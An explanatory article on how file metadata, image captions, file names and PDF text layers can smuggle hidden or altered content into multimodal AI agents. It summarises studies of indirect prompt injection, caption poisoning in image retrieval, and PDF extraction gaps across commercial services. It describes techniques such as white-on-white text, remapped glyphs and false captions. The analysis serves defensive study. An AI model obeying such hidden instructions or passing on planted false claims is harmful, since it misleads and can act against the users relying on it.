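# File metadata, polyglot files and format confusion as attacks on multimodal AI agents

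## How a file becomes something a model reads

A multimodal agent is an AI system that takes in text, images and documents and can act through tools such as a browser, a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or email. Companies and private users give these agents invoices to pay, CVs to rank and reports to summarise. A chain of ordinary software processes each file before the model receives it, and determines which programs handle the file, which parts reach the model, and in what form. Attackers can exploit that chain without tampering with the model. They can put text where software reads it but people do not look, or pass off a file of one format as another.

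### What a file holds

A file is a sequence of bytes. A format is a set of rules for interpreting those bytes, and a parser is a program that applies the rules. Applications usually choose a parser based on the file's extension or a short signature inside the file. Either can be misleading, and some files, called polyglot files, are valid in two or more formats at once.

A file's displayed content is the words, photographs and charts that a renderer, the program that draws the file, puts on the screen. The human view is what a person sees on opening the file in its usual application with default settings. Files also hold metadata, such as an author's name or the date of a photograph, which describes the file but is not displayed. Some also hold active content, meaning scripts, macros or external references that a program may run or fetch.

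Metadata is easy to overlook, even when it serves a legitimate purpose. Anthropic's developer guide *Code execution tool* says that images, video and audio Claude produces in the company's sandbox carry a signed credential in their metadata, which names Anthropic as the issuer and records a time. The credential adds a few kilobytes to the file but doesn't change how a picture looks, and taking a screenshot or converting the file to another format removes it. Any part of a file or page that can hold text, such as a metadata field, an image description or a speaker note, is a carrier, and it can hold a hostile instruction as easily as an honest label.

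The distinction between what a file displays and what it contains is least clear in PDFs. A PDF draws the shapes of letters on the page and separately stores machine-readable text, called the text layer, so that people can search, copy or listen to the document. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) point out that the international PDF standard does not require the two to match. They do not treat this as a defect. The standard was written before people fed documents to language models, and the separate text layer serves accessibility well.

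### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that a model reads while doing someone else's task, and the model may obey them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV instructing the model to approve it. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) lists invisible text and metadata fields among the places in a document where such lines can sit. The damage is limited to a bad answer if the model can only write one. But if it can also send email or run commands, David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access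 to those tools.

The weakness comes from how a language model takes its input. Software splits everything the model will read into tokens, small units such as fragments of words, and joins them into a single sequence, from which the model predicts what comes next. That sequence contains the developer's rules, the user's question and the file's contents. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the typed text as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. Developers can mark a file's text as data and train models to give the developer's instructions more weight than anything in a document, but these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed. David C therefore thinks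 prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and recommends limiting what a system can do after it has read something untrusted.

McHugh and colleagues, whose employer develops defences against these attacks, cite a benchmark by Yi and colleagues in which every model tested was vulnerable, and the more capable models were often more vulnerable. The benchmark tested an earlier generation of models and the rates will have changed since, but David C's argument does not depend on those rates.

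### Four ingestion paths

An ingestion path is the chain of software that turns a file into what the model receives. Suppose a supplier sends a company a sixty-page report as a PDF, and an employee gives it to an AI system to summarise. The report contains ordinary prose, a revenue chart, a table of costs, and an author's name in the document properties. It also contains a paragraph in white letters on a white background, left over from a draft. The file can take one of four ingestion paths, and the path determines what the model receives.

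The system may convert every page to an image and pass the images to a vision model, which accepts both images and text. This preserves the chart and the layout of the table. The white paragraph disappears, as it does for a human reader, and so does the author's name, because no page shows it. Some fine detail may also be lost, because Gemini shrinks large pages to at most 3,072 pixels a side, according to Google's guide *Document understanding*. Liu and Ming consider page images the strongest defence against a text layer that differs from the page, if a service uses them consistently.

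Few services appear to rely on page images alone. OpenAI's *File inputs* explains that the company's API extracts both text and page images from a PDF and sends both to the model. Developers can lower the detail of the images, but the model still receives the text. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes the same arrangement, with each page's text next to its image, and Google also gives Gemini 3 models the text embedded in the PDF. The white paragraph can therefore reach the model as text even though it is missing from the image. Liu and Ming found one product, the Gemini web chat, that behaved as though it used only images for documents of up to 80 pages. At 120 pages, it behaved as though it had switched to extracted text, without notifying the user.

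On the second path, a program called an extractor turns the file into text for the model. The text includes the prose and often the white paragraph, but not the chart. It also includes the numbers in the cost table, but they may be out of order, because a PDF places fragments of text by their coordinates and can list them in any sequence. An extractor that follows the file's sequence may read down a column where a person reads across. Letters can also change, because the extractor has to look up which character each code in the file stands for. If the font's lookup information is missing, different extractors fall back on different rules. Any difference between the human view and the text that an extractor passes on is called an extraction divergence.

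Saving the report in another format changes what is lost. OpenAI's interface extracts only the text from a Word or PowerPoint file, without embedded images or charts, and the company advises customers who need the charts to convert the file to PDF first. Google treats formats other than PDF as plain text and warns that charts and formatting will be lost. If the supplier sends the cost table as a spreadsheet, OpenAI's interface reads at most the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-written summary.

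Extraction also throws away the appearance of the text, which matters for security. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, a set of test files for hidden instructions in PDFs, observe that flattening a document into text can discard positions, fonts and drawing modes. The white paragraph then reaches the model looking like every other paragraph. A filter that runs after extraction can check only the wording, which in a hidden-text attack is often less suspicious than the fact that somebody hid it.

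The third path gives the agent the file's location and a set of tools, and lets it choose which software to use. Anthropic's sandbox, for example, includes Python libraries for PDF, Word and PowerPoint files and several programs for unpacking archives. The agent can use such tools to reach any part of the report, whether by printing the author's name, listing the document's internal parts or rendering a page as an image. But it receives only what its commands return, and two runs on the same report may open different parts of it. According to Anthropic's reference pages for Claude Code, its coding agent, the file-reading tool returns images as pictures and reads PDFs of more than ten pages in ranges of up to twenty, so the supplier's report would need at least three calls. For a spreadsheet or zip archive, the tool returns an error message with instructions to use a shell command, a script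 or an existing skill for that format.

A retrieval store, the last of the four, gives the model excerpts instead of the whole document. Software extracts the text, cuts it into chunks and computes an embedding for each chunk, a list of numbers that places passages of similar meaning close together. When somebody asks a question, the system searches the store and passes the closest matches to the model. According to OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide, the defaults are 800 tokens per chunk, 400 of them shared with the next chunk, and at most ten results per search. Anthropic estimates that a typical PDF page holds 1,500 to 3,000 tokens, so a sixty-page report would have at least 90,000 tokens and produce at least 224 chunks. Ten chunks cover at most 8,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the report.

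Retrieval loses more of the file, on top of what the extractor already lost. The cost table may be retrieved without the footnote that qualifies it. Pictures may be missing altogether. In the documentation for an older file-search product, OpenAI listed reading images inside documents as not yet supported. Because the store keeps the extracted text after the upload, a colleague who has never seen the report may ask a question months later and receive an answer that draws on the white paragraph. Deleting the file stops this, but OpenAI warns that searches can still return its content for a short while afterwards.

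One product may process files in several ways. According to OpenAI's help page *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, the product reads a PDF attached to a message as text and pictures, but reads the same PDF as text only if it is saved among a project's files. It normally uses Python code to read spreadsheets. The first 110,000 tokens of a single long document go directly to the model, and the rest goes only to a private search index. OpenAI cautions that these details may change without notice. An employee who uploads the supplier's report is therefore unlikely to know which version of it the model read. Knowing which model it was is not enough, because Liu and Ming found that the same model could take in different hidden or altered text depending on the service used to reach it.

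### Three kinds of failure

Text that no person saw may reach the model, as the white paragraph does. Indirect prompt injection through files relies on this failure when the attacker wants to hide the instruction from the user. The hidden text doesn't have to be a command, however. Liu and Ming tested commercial services with plain statements and false answers instead, and when such text got through, the models usually treated it as ordinary evidence from the document. A false sales figure in white letters could make the employee's summary wrong without telling the model to do anything.

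True content may also reach the model altered, or not at all. The scrambled cost table, the missing chart and row 1,001 of the spreadsheet are examples. None of these involves a hidden instruction, so a filter that looks for hidden text may find nothing. Most need no attacker, but an attacker who knows how an extractor behaves can cause them deliberately.

Liu and Ming define both problems formally. Let V(D) be the claims a person can see in a document D, and Xₑ(D) the claims an extractor e passes on. The extraction is sound if Xₑ(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it. It is complete if it omits nothing in V(D) whose absence would change the task's outcome. Invented and altered claims break soundness, and lost claims break completeness. What counts as material depends on the task. The missing chart matters for a question about revenue but not for one about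 the supplier's address.

Well before language models were reading people's documents, researchers had shown that the content a file displays can differ from the content software extracts from it. In *PDF Mirage*, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) made PDFs that showed a reader one thing and gave automated services another. With these PDFs, a colluding author and reviewer could steer the software that academic conferences used to match papers with reviewers, and a plagiarist could aim for a small, natural-looking similarity score from the plagiarism detection service Turnitin. The researchers also got PDFs indexed by Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo under keywords unrelated to what the page displayed. None of these attacks involved instructions to a model. Markwood and colleagues noted that people tend to trust PDFs because they look the same on every computer and are hard to edit with common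 software, which made the mismatch more useful to a cheat.

The affected services could have used optical character recognition to read the page as a picture, but avoided it because it requires extra processing. Liu and Ming suspect that the Gemini chat's behaviour changes on long documents for a similar reason, since every page adds more image processing.

The remaining failure is that a file reaches a program that should never have opened it. Services sort files by type before reading them, and a wrong label or a polyglot file can send bytes to a parser the operator never meant to use. Often the result is only an error message. But the program may also run a script from the file, or the file may trigger a bug in the program, and both can happen before the model receives any tokens. Training a model to disregard instructions in documents doesn't prevent either. Sorting is harder to control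 when agents open files themselves, because after an error such as the one Claude Code returns for a spreadsheet, the model chooses the next program. Anthropic's sandbox has no internet access, which limits the harm a bad choice can do there. Claude Code can also run on the user's own computer, where the main check is a request for permission before most commands. In auto mode, a classifier answers most of those requests for the user.

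## Image metadata: EXIF fields, captions and file names

Suppose an insurer uses a multimodal agent to sort car damage claims, and a customer submits a JPEG of a dented door. A person who opens the file sees only the door, but the file may also contain dozens of labelled metadata fields. The camera, an editing program or the customer may have filled these in, and some can hold whole sentences. A model given only the picture does not receive these fields, but an agent that processes the file with other software may receive them.

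### What the fields hold

Three standards cover most image metadata, and a single file can use all of them. Cameras and phones fill in EXIF (Exchangeable Image File Format) fields automatically. These record how and where a photograph was taken and with what kind of camera, according to CCI Wiki's *Intro to Exif Image Metadata*, a teaching page from an arts university. IPTC fields, named after the International Press Telecommunications Council, a news-industry body, hold information for picture desks, such as captions, keywords, credits and copyright notices. XMP (Extensible Metadata Platform), which Adobe introduced, stores the same kinds of information as structured text and lets software makers add their own fields. Because the standards overlap, one photograph can carry several descriptions, which may disagree if an editor updated only one.

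Most camera fields hold a number or a date and have little room for anything else, but titles, captions, descriptions, keywords and authors' names are free text. OpenImageIO's *Metadata conventions*, the reference for an image-processing library, defines the description field as a string for a description, title, caption or comments, and anyone with a metadata editor can rewrite that field.

Most people don't see a photograph's metadata fields when they look at it, though the fields aren't secret. On a Mac, a person can read some of them by opening "Get Info" and expanding a panel, but few people do that first.

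### What a vision model receives

Before a model processes a JPEG, a decoder turns the compressed picture into a grid of colour values. The model's vision encoder then cuts the grid into small squares and converts each square into numbers the rest of the model can use. The metadata is stored in separate blocks of the file and adds no pixels to the grid, so the encoder does not receive text written in the description field.

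Anthropic's developer guide *Vision* states that Claude divides images into squares of 28 by 28 pixels, each counting as one token. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels therefore uses 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. The formula depends only on width and height, so an image uses the same number of tokens whether its description field is empty or a thousand words long. The guide also states that Claude "does not parse or receive any metadata from images passed to it."

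The rule applies even to the signed credential in images that Claude produces. The credential follows C2PA, an open standard that camera manufacturers also use. Anthropic warns developers that Claude can't determine whether an image is AI-generated. *Check if a file was made with Claude* describes a separate tool that Anthropic offers for reading the credential.

OpenAI's developer guide lists a slightly broader limitation, that its vision models do not process original file names or metadata. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* says the same for ChatGPT users. Anthropic's image guide does not address file names.

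Anthropic and OpenAI give developers a written assurance that their models do not read EXIF fields from images, but Google gives none in its main guides to image input. Its Gemini API guide covers formats, token counts and rotation but not metadata or file names. The best practices and limitations in Google Cloud's *Image understanding* also omit both. This omission does not suggest that Gemini reads EXIF fields, since a decoder produces the same grid of pixels whichever company built the model.

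Google is more specific about file names, but only in its technical reference. A program that sends Gemini an image can attach a display name, which is a label or file name that distinguishes the file from others. According to Google Cloud's *Blob*, Gemini calls use this name only when the developer has switched on server-side tools (code execution, Google Search or web address retrieval). According to older wording still present in pub.dev's *displayName property*, part of the documentation for a Dart package, Gemini's content-generation calls did not use the name at all. Developers who relied on the older wording would now be wrong whenever they enabled one of these tools.

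The EXIF orientation field can change what a model sees without adding any words. It records which way up a photograph should be displayed. If software discards the field without rotating the image, the model may receive it sideways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all caution developers about rotated images.

### How metadata becomes text again

The assurances from Anthropic and OpenAI apply to images sent directly to the model. They do not cover programs that read the file before the model does, or programs that the model runs.

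#### Metadata readers and scripts

Suppose the insurer's staff ask the agent whether the customer took the photograph on the day of the accident. This can rarely be determined from the pixels, but the EXIF date may help. An agent with a shell would sensibly run a metadata reader such as ExifTool, which is long established and handles EXIF, IPTC, XMP and C2PA data in many file formats. The reader prints the fields as text, and the agent's software passes that text to the model as the command's output.

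By default, ExifTool prints every field it recognises, so the model can also receive the description, keywords and author's name when the question is only about the date, unless the command requests that field alone. Either way, the companies' assurances remain accurate, because the model received the metadata from a tool and not from the image.

Some agent tools return an image's metadata even when the agent needs only a description. For example, *image-to-markdown*, a listing in the tool directory Glama, describes a tool that takes the location of an image and returns text containing both a description and the file's metadata.

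No known published test measures how often an agent obeys a hostile instruction placed in an EXIF, IPTC or XMP field after running a metadata reader, though someone may well have run one. Job applicants have reportedly tried hiding text in their photographs, as described later with other incidents. The attack is plausible because documentation for metadata readers and agents shows that the text can reach the agent, and language models are known to be vulnerable to instructions in tool results.

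#### Converters

A converter is an extractor that handles files of many kinds. Microsoft's open-source MarkItDown is a popular example, and its output uses Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists. For JPEG and PNG images, a third-party manual lists ten fields that the converter writes out when the file contains them:

- Title, caption, description, keywords, artist and author, all of which are free text
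- The image's dimensions
- The date of the photograph and the creation date
- The GPS position

MarkItDown outputs image metadata only if ExifTool is installed, and it rejects ExifTool versions with a known security flaw (the section on file-reading software covers such flaws). Two companies can therefore run MarkItDown on the same photograph and give their models different text.

Developers can also connect a vision model to MarkItDown, which then adds a written description of the picture below the metadata. In the manual's sample output, this text appears under the heading "Description", but a metadata field in the file can have the same label. A model reading the output can tell only from the layout which text was generated from the pixels and which came from whoever last edited the file.

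The sources disagree about whether words inside the picture reach the output. Microsoft's introduction to the program, copied in eblab's *MarkItDown*, advertises "EXIF metadata and OCR" (optical character recognition) for images, but the third-party manual states that the image converter does not perform OCR. If the manual is right, then without a vision model the converter drops text visible in the photograph, such as a warning sign, while keeping a metadata description that people looking at the photograph don't see.

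That is an extraction divergence in both directions at once, and it can happen without an attacker. It also means that a company loses the vision encoder's safeguard when it converts images to text to save money or simplify its software. Developers can check for the problem by converting a photograph with known metadata and reading the output.

#### Retrieval frameworks

LlamaIndex's *Defining and Customizing Documents* describes a more general route for metadata to reach a model. Developers use the LlamaIndex framework to connect documents to language models, often through a retrieval store. Each document has a metadata dictionary of labelled values, such as a file name, category or author. By default, the framework adds these values to the document's text both when it computes a passage's embedding and when it sends the passage to the model.

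LlamaIndex copies a document's metadata to every chunk, so a title in that metadata would reach the model whichever passage a search returned. A paragraph hidden in the document's text, by contrast, reaches the model only if the search retrieves its chunk.

The dictionary holds only what the developer or the file-loading software puts there, so EXIF fields such as a photograph's description reach the model by this route only if some program copies them across. File names get in more easily because the documentation shows developers a short function that sets them for a whole folder.

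A developer on LlamaIndex's community forum reported finding a file name in the prompts that the framework sent to OpenAI. The name was a string of random characters that differed between otherwise identical requests, and the developer suspected that it was making the model's answers vary. Another participant explained that the framework includes metadata automatically and gave the settings that leave it out, which the developer tried and thought worked. This is a single forum exchange about a harmless string, but it shows that somebody could build a working system without knowing what text the model received.

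LlamaIndex lets developers exclude a metadata field from the text the model reads, from the text used for the embedding, or from both. A developer might keep a file name in the embedding because it helps the search, but leave it out of the model's text. A function prints both versions of the text so that developers can check them before deployment. Excluding a field from the model's text stops any instruction in it from reaching the model through the metadata dictionary, but a field that remains in the embedding can still influence which passages the search returns.

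#### File names

The sender of a file normally chooses its name, so an attacker can put text there. The name is stored separately from the image, and people see it, at least in a folder. But they seldom read it as a message, and a long name may not fit on the screen.

OpenAI's assurance covers only a name that accompanies an uploaded picture. An agent with a shell can still encounter file names, because it needs a file's path to open it and sees the name of everything in a folder when it lists the contents. Google's change to the display name may also be meant to identify files, since code that handles several images has to tell them apart, but the company's reference doesn't give a reason.

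Developers can also put image names in the prompt themselves. When a request contains several images, Anthropic advises introducing each one with a short label such as "Image 1:", and Google Cloud suggests numbers or letters. These labels are safe because the developer writes them, but a developer who copies each customer's original file name into the prompt lets customers write part of it.

The companies' guides state when a file name reaches the model, but they contain no measurements of how models respond to a malicious one. The easiest precaution is to give each file a neutral name on arrival and keep the original name in a record that the model does not read. Removing the fields inside the image takes more work, which the section on cleaning files covers.

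### False captions in searchable image collections

The most detailed experiment on image "metadata" is in *Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, 2026), which tests an attack called MM-MEPA on systems that answer questions by searching a database of pictures. Metadata here means the text that the database stores with each picture, such as a caption, tags or alternative text, not the EXIF block in the image file. (Alt text on web pages, which browsing agents read directly, has its own section.) The attacker changes or adds only captions and leaves the pictures untouched. This fits organisations that control their images but let many people write the descriptions, including shopping sites and news archives.

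The system has two parts. A retriever compares the user's question with each entry in the database and selects the best matches. A generator, which is a vision model, then reads the selected pictures and captions and writes the answer. The retriever computes an embedding for the question, the picture and the caption, and ranks each entry by a weighted sum:

score(q, I, t) = α⟨e_q, e_img⟩ + (1 − α)⟨e_q, e_meta⟩

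Here q is the question, I is the image, t is its caption, and the three e terms are their embeddings. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is higher when two embeddings point in similar directions. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the image counts relative to the caption.

In an example with invented numbers, a user asks about the roof of a particular railway station, and α is 0.5. The right photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to the question and its caption 0.70, so the entry scores 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.50. A photograph of another station has a similarity of 0.25 and its caption 0.40, so that entry scores 0.325. An attacker then rewrites the second caption to raise its similarity to 0.90. The wrong entry now scores 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.575 and ranks first, although its photograph hasn't changed.

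A system that gave more weight to pictures would resist this change. At α = 0.9, the right entry scores 0.34 and the altered one 0.315. At α = 1, captions would not affect the ranking, but a false caption could still mislead the generator if the system selected its entry for the picture, because the generator reads the captions of all selected entries.

Edemacu and Shokri used 230 questions from MultimodalQA and 2,511 from WebQA, two benchmarks of questions about images and text. They combined four retrievers (CLIP, FLAVA, OpenCLIP and SigLIP) with two generators (BLIP-2 and LLaVA). For each question, they added one false caption to the database. The attacker knew which question to target, but not which retriever or generator was used. The retriever passed on one entry per question for MultimodalQA and two for WebQA. An attack counted as successful if the generator's answer appeared word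 for word in the false caption.

The table gives their results in percent. "Before" and "after" refer to the addition of the false captions, and accuracy is that of BLIP-2.

| Questions | Retriever | Right image retrieved, before → after | False caption retrieved | Accuracy, before → after | Attack success, BLIP-2 / LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA | CLIP | 96.5 → 57.4 | 40.4 | 44.8 → 31.3 | 50.0 / 40.1 |
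| MultimodalQA | FLAVA | 69.1 → 44.3 | 38.3 | 37.8 → 26.1 | 48.0 / 36.6 |
| MultimodalQA | OpenCLIP | 97.8 → 55.7 | 43.5 | 44.8 → 29.1 | 53.0 / 40.1 |
| MultimodalQA | SigLIP | 15.2 → 1.3 | 86.5 | 29.1 → 7.4 | 91.6 / 73.3 |
| WebQA | CLIP | 66.1 → 52.8 | 89.1 | 36.0 → 5.8 | 64.5 / 52.4 |
| WebQA | FLAVA | 68.4 → 54.1 | 89.1 | 36.8 → 6.1 | 63.9 / 51.6 |
| WebQA | OpenCLIP | 78.5 → 64.8 | 94.1 | 34.5 → 4.5 | 66.7 / 54.7 |
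| WebQA | SigLIP | 15.7 → 14.3 | 11.4 | 32.4 → 28.1 | 25.4 / 24.2 |

The highest reported success rates are 91% on MultimodalQA and 66% on WebQA. The 91% comes from a single pairing, SigLIP with BLIP-2. Even before any attack, SigLIP found the right image for only 15.2% of the MultimodalQA questions, so a caption written to match the question had little competition. With the other three retrievers, success on the same questions ranged from about 37% to 53%. On WebQA, SigLIP was the hardest retriever to fool, so the 91% is weak evidence of how vulnerable it is in general.

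The success rates are probably somewhat too high as well. With CLIP and BLIP-2 on MultimodalQA, the system retrieved the false caption for 40.4% of the questions, yet the reported success rate is 50.0%. The generator cannot copy a caption it never received, so some of its answers must have matched words in the caption by coincidence, which can easily happen when an answer is short. Edemacu and Shokri could have measured how often this happens by applying the same test to the system's answers before the attack, but they report only retrieval and accuracy for that system.

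The fall in accuracy is better evidence because it has a baseline, and it is large on WebQA. With OpenCLIP, the attack reduced the share of all questions that the generator, BLIP-2, answered correctly from 34.5% to 4.5%. BLIP-2 still received the right image for 64.8% of the questions and received the false caption for 94.1%, so it received both for at least 58.9%. The right image seems not to have helped it much when the false caption was also present.

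A newer generator might do better, although it would not change the effect on ranking. BLIP-2 and LLaVA date from 2023, and even without an attack neither answered more than 60% of the questions in either set correctly. Current models may be more likely to detect when a caption contradicts a picture or another source, but a picture often cannot show whether a caption is true. A photograph of a station, for example, does not show the year it opened.

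Edemacu and Shokri also tested two defences. They first reworded the questions, in case the false captions worked only against the exact wording they targeted. The attack's highest success rate fell only from 91.6% to 87.1% on MultimodalQA and from 66.7% to 62.9% on WebQA. They then measured how well each caption matched its picture. False captions scored much the same as genuine ones, so a filter strict enough to remove them would also remove many genuine captions. A caption can match a picture and still be wrong about the fact the user wants. The researchers suggest comparing captions with particular regions of the image, or looking for disagreement between several retrievers, but tested neither.

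## PDF files: the page and the text behind it

When someone sends a photograph directly to Claude or ChatGPT, the model receives the picture without its metadata. When someone sends a PDF, the model usually receives the text layer as well as the page, and the two may not match. Researchers have measured how much they can differ and identified which products pass the mismatch on to the model.

### Why a PDF has two readings

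A PDF draws text as shapes called glyphs and identifies each one by a numeric code. To display a contract that reads "Payment is due within 30 days", the renderer looks up each code in the document's font and draws the matching shape. It can do this even if the file doesn't record which character each shape represents, such as the 3 in "30".

An extractor gets that record from a separate table in the font, which assigns a character to each code. If the table is missing, the extractor can try to infer the character from the glyph's name or, failing that, treat the code itself as a character. Even when the table is present, it can assign the character 9 to a code whose glyph is drawn as a 3. The renderer then displays a 3 and the extractor returns a 9, although both are following the format's rules.

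A PDF can also attach replacement text to part of a page, for software to read instead of the drawing. The PDF Association, which develops the standard, describes legitimate uses for both replacement text and character tables in its *FAQ* on AI. Replacement text supplies the words in a logo or the letter in an ornamental initial, which the file stores as a picture. Character tables let software recover the letters of a decorative typeface that would confuse optical character recognition (OCR).

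Scanned documents often contain invisible text too. Scanning software recognises the words in the picture and lays an invisible copy over them, so people can select and search the text. An extractor that discarded all invisible text would get no text from such a document.

### Four kinds of divergence

In a June 2026 study, Liu and Ming catalogue 25 "extraction gaps". Each is a feature of the format, or an error that most software tolerates, that lets a page look normal while an extractor returns something different from what the page shows. They sort the gaps into four families by cause, and the contract can illustrate all four.

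With replaced text, a page can show "30 days" while the extractor returns "90 days". The false number comes from the file's character table or replacement text, which the renderer ignores when it draws the page. The file contains no extra paragraph, and a reader can see everything drawn on the page.

Hidden text (eleven gaps) adds words to the page that a reader can't see, such as a clause that waives the late fee. Colour, transparency, size, position or an object on top can make text invisible. Many extractors read the PDF's instruction to draw the words without checking whether they would be visible.

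A changed reading order (three gaps) leaves every word visible and correct but gives the model the words in a different sequence. This could happen to the cost table in the supplier's report. If the contract lists services in one column and fees in another, the model may match services with the wrong fees.

Font-decoding errors (eight gaps) arise when a font lacks information that extractors rely on. The renderer still draws "30 days" correctly, but the extractor has to guess. Depending on the program, it may return the right text, the same letters in another order, Chinese characters, or nothing.

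Only the hidden-text family relies on words that the reader can't see. A filter that looks for invisible text therefore has nothing to remove in the other three families, which contain 14 of the 25 gaps. The four families also differ in how much control they give an attacker. Replaced or hidden text can supply a whole false paragraph, whereas a changed order or a decoding error is better suited to corrupting a short answer, such as a number or a reference code.

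Hidden text can also reach a model by accident. People who black out names in a PDF sometimes mark them for removal but never complete the step that deletes them. The PDF Association warns that an AI system may then read the personal information the marks were meant to protect.

### Testing PDF software and commercial services

To find the gaps, Liu and Ming started from a machine-readable version of the PDF rules and had a language model suggest where two programs might behave differently. They then tested its suggestions. Of 532 groups of test files, 154 made at least two open-source programs disagree, and in 72 the disagreement affected the extracted text. Many of the 72 had a common cause, so Liu and Ming merged these and kept only the cases in which the page looked the same every time. This left 25 gaps, which they don't present as a complete list.

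The researchers then ran one small PDF per gap through 16 processing stacks, which are programs or combinations of programs that read PDFs. Ten could both draw a page and extract its text, so the researchers compared each stack's text with its own drawing. The other six only produced text. Every gap caused a divergence in at least one stack, and no stack avoided them all. Among the ten, Adobe Acrobat had the fewest divergences, with 9, and PDFium, the PDF engine in Google Chrome, had the most, with 22. Acrobat's text export also failed on several of the other 16 files, but the researchers counted those failures separately. Among the text-only stacks, the count ranged from 10 for LlamaParse to 20 for PyPDF.

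A parser divergence matters to a user only if it changes the answer. In March 2026, Liu and Ming tested seven commercial services through their official APIs, the interfaces that developers' programs use. They wrote 36 one-page documents, at least one for each gap. Some contained a false paragraph that did not appear on the page and came with a request for a short summary. Others came with a factual question that the extracted text and the visible text answered differently. The requests were ordinary and contained no hint that anything was wrong.

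The researchers sent each document to each service ten times and counted a gap as exposed if the model gave the false content at least once. By that measure, the number of exposed gaps ranged from 12 of 25 for Gemini 3 to 21 of 25 for GPT-5.4.

One success in ten attempts is a lenient standard, but a stricter one would have changed the results little. In the summary tests, 65 of the 69 combinations of gap and service that succeeded at least once did so at least eight times. In the question tests, the figure was 96 of 100. A service usually either consistently let a gap through or consistently blocked it, as one would expect if fixed software determined the outcome.

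The study also has a baseline, which the experiment on false captions lacked. Liu and Ming removed the gap from each of the 36 documents, kept the visible page and the request the same, and ran each document five times on each of the seven services. None of these 1,260 control runs produced the false claim or answer, so the models were not guessing it or inferring it from the page. Liu and Ming also read every successful summary and did not count those in which the model only warned about hidden text.

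The services differed in which kinds of gaps they exposed, as well as how many. Gemini 3 exposed ten of the eleven hidden-text gaps but gave no false answers through font-decoding errors. Qwen-Long, a Chinese model with its own file-processing route, exposed all three reading-order gaps. GPT-5.4 exposed every replaced-text and hidden-text gap and most of the font-decoding gaps.

The false content contained no commands, so these figures are not success rates for prompt injection. Liu and Ming left open whether a model would obey a command delivered the same way.

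Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) reached a similar result with fewer methods. They altered the link between glyphs and characters and tested the resulting PDFs on six platforms. Most of the platforms that relied on extracted text read the wrong words, while those that used OCR on the drawn page did not. They recommend that security-sensitive systems read the drawn page, an approach discussed in the section on cleaning files.

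### The same model by different routes

People often reach the same model through different products, such as its maker's API, a cloud company's service or a web chat. Liu and Ming repeated their tests on these routes. The table shows how many of the 25 gaps each one exposed.

| Model | Official API | Maker's web chat | Cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 | 17 (Microsoft Azure) |
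| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 | 15 (Amazon Bedrock) |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 for up to 80 pages, 21 for 120 pages | – |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 | – |
| Qwen | 17 | 13 | – |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 | – |

Neither the web chat nor the API was safer for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had four more gaps in its web chat than through the API, and GPT-5.4 had two fewer. The Qwen figures compare two different models, because Qwen-Long had no web chat and the researchers used Qwen 3.5 for that test. They also tested the web chats by hand, so a difference of one gap, as with Grok, is weak evidence that either route is safer.

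The clearest case is the Gemini web chat, which appears to switch from page images to extracted text for long files. Liu and Ming lengthened their files by adding harmless pages before the altered one. None of the 25 gaps worked at 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked at 120 pages, including every replaced-text and hidden-text gap. A long file in the chat was more vulnerable than a short one sent through the API. Testing the chat with a few short PDFs would not have revealed the risk in a long document such as an annual report.

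The results suggest that the ingestion path matters more than the model. They differed between routes, but Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which vary widely in ability, all exposed the same 15 gaps through the API. If more capable models were better at detecting false text, Opus should have exposed fewer.

OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 each exposed 21 gaps, and GPT-5.5 exposed 18. The three that disappeared all involved text placed off the page or shrunk almost to nothing. Azure's version of GPT-5.4 had already closed the same three and one reading-order gap. Liu and Ming infer that both services had begun to filter text with impossible sizes or positions, while replaced text and font-decoding errors still got through.

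The researchers could only infer this from the answers, because they could not look inside the commercial services. A gap might also fail because the model received the false text and disregarded it, which would produce the same score. The researchers could check more directly with Ollama and LM Studio, two programs for running models on a personal computer, by inspecting the text that each program passed to its model. Ollama passed on the false content for 16 gaps and LM Studio for 17. A local extractor can therefore be as easy to mislead as a remote one, even though keeping a document on one's own machine protects its privacy.

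Sending page images alongside the text may not solve the problem either. If OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing this in March, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answers even though they had received images of the true page. A model could compare the image with the text and report a conflict, but the models in these tests often didn't.

#### What the makers document

Companies publish some of the rules that determine whether a model receives a PDF's text, its page images or both. According to *Upload files to Claude*, Anthropic's help page for the Claude app, Claude analyses text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only text in those of 101 to 1,000 pages. Anthropic's API guide describes page images and text for requests of up to 600 pages, or 100 for models with a smaller context window. Claude could therefore receive a 150-page contract as text and images through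 a developer's program, but as text alone through the app.

This resembles the switch in the Gemini web chat, except that Anthropic tells users about it. Liu and Ming's web-chat result for Sonnet 4.6 comes from short files, so the 19 gaps do not show what happens in the text-only range, where the model would have no page image to check the text against.

An intermediary can add its own rules. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, offers several programs for processing PDFs. It forwards all the text the chosen program extracts, but at most eight of the images it produces. If the model doesn't accept images, OpenRouter sends only the text. Switching to a cheaper model can therefore change how the system reads a PDF, even if the developer changes nothing else.

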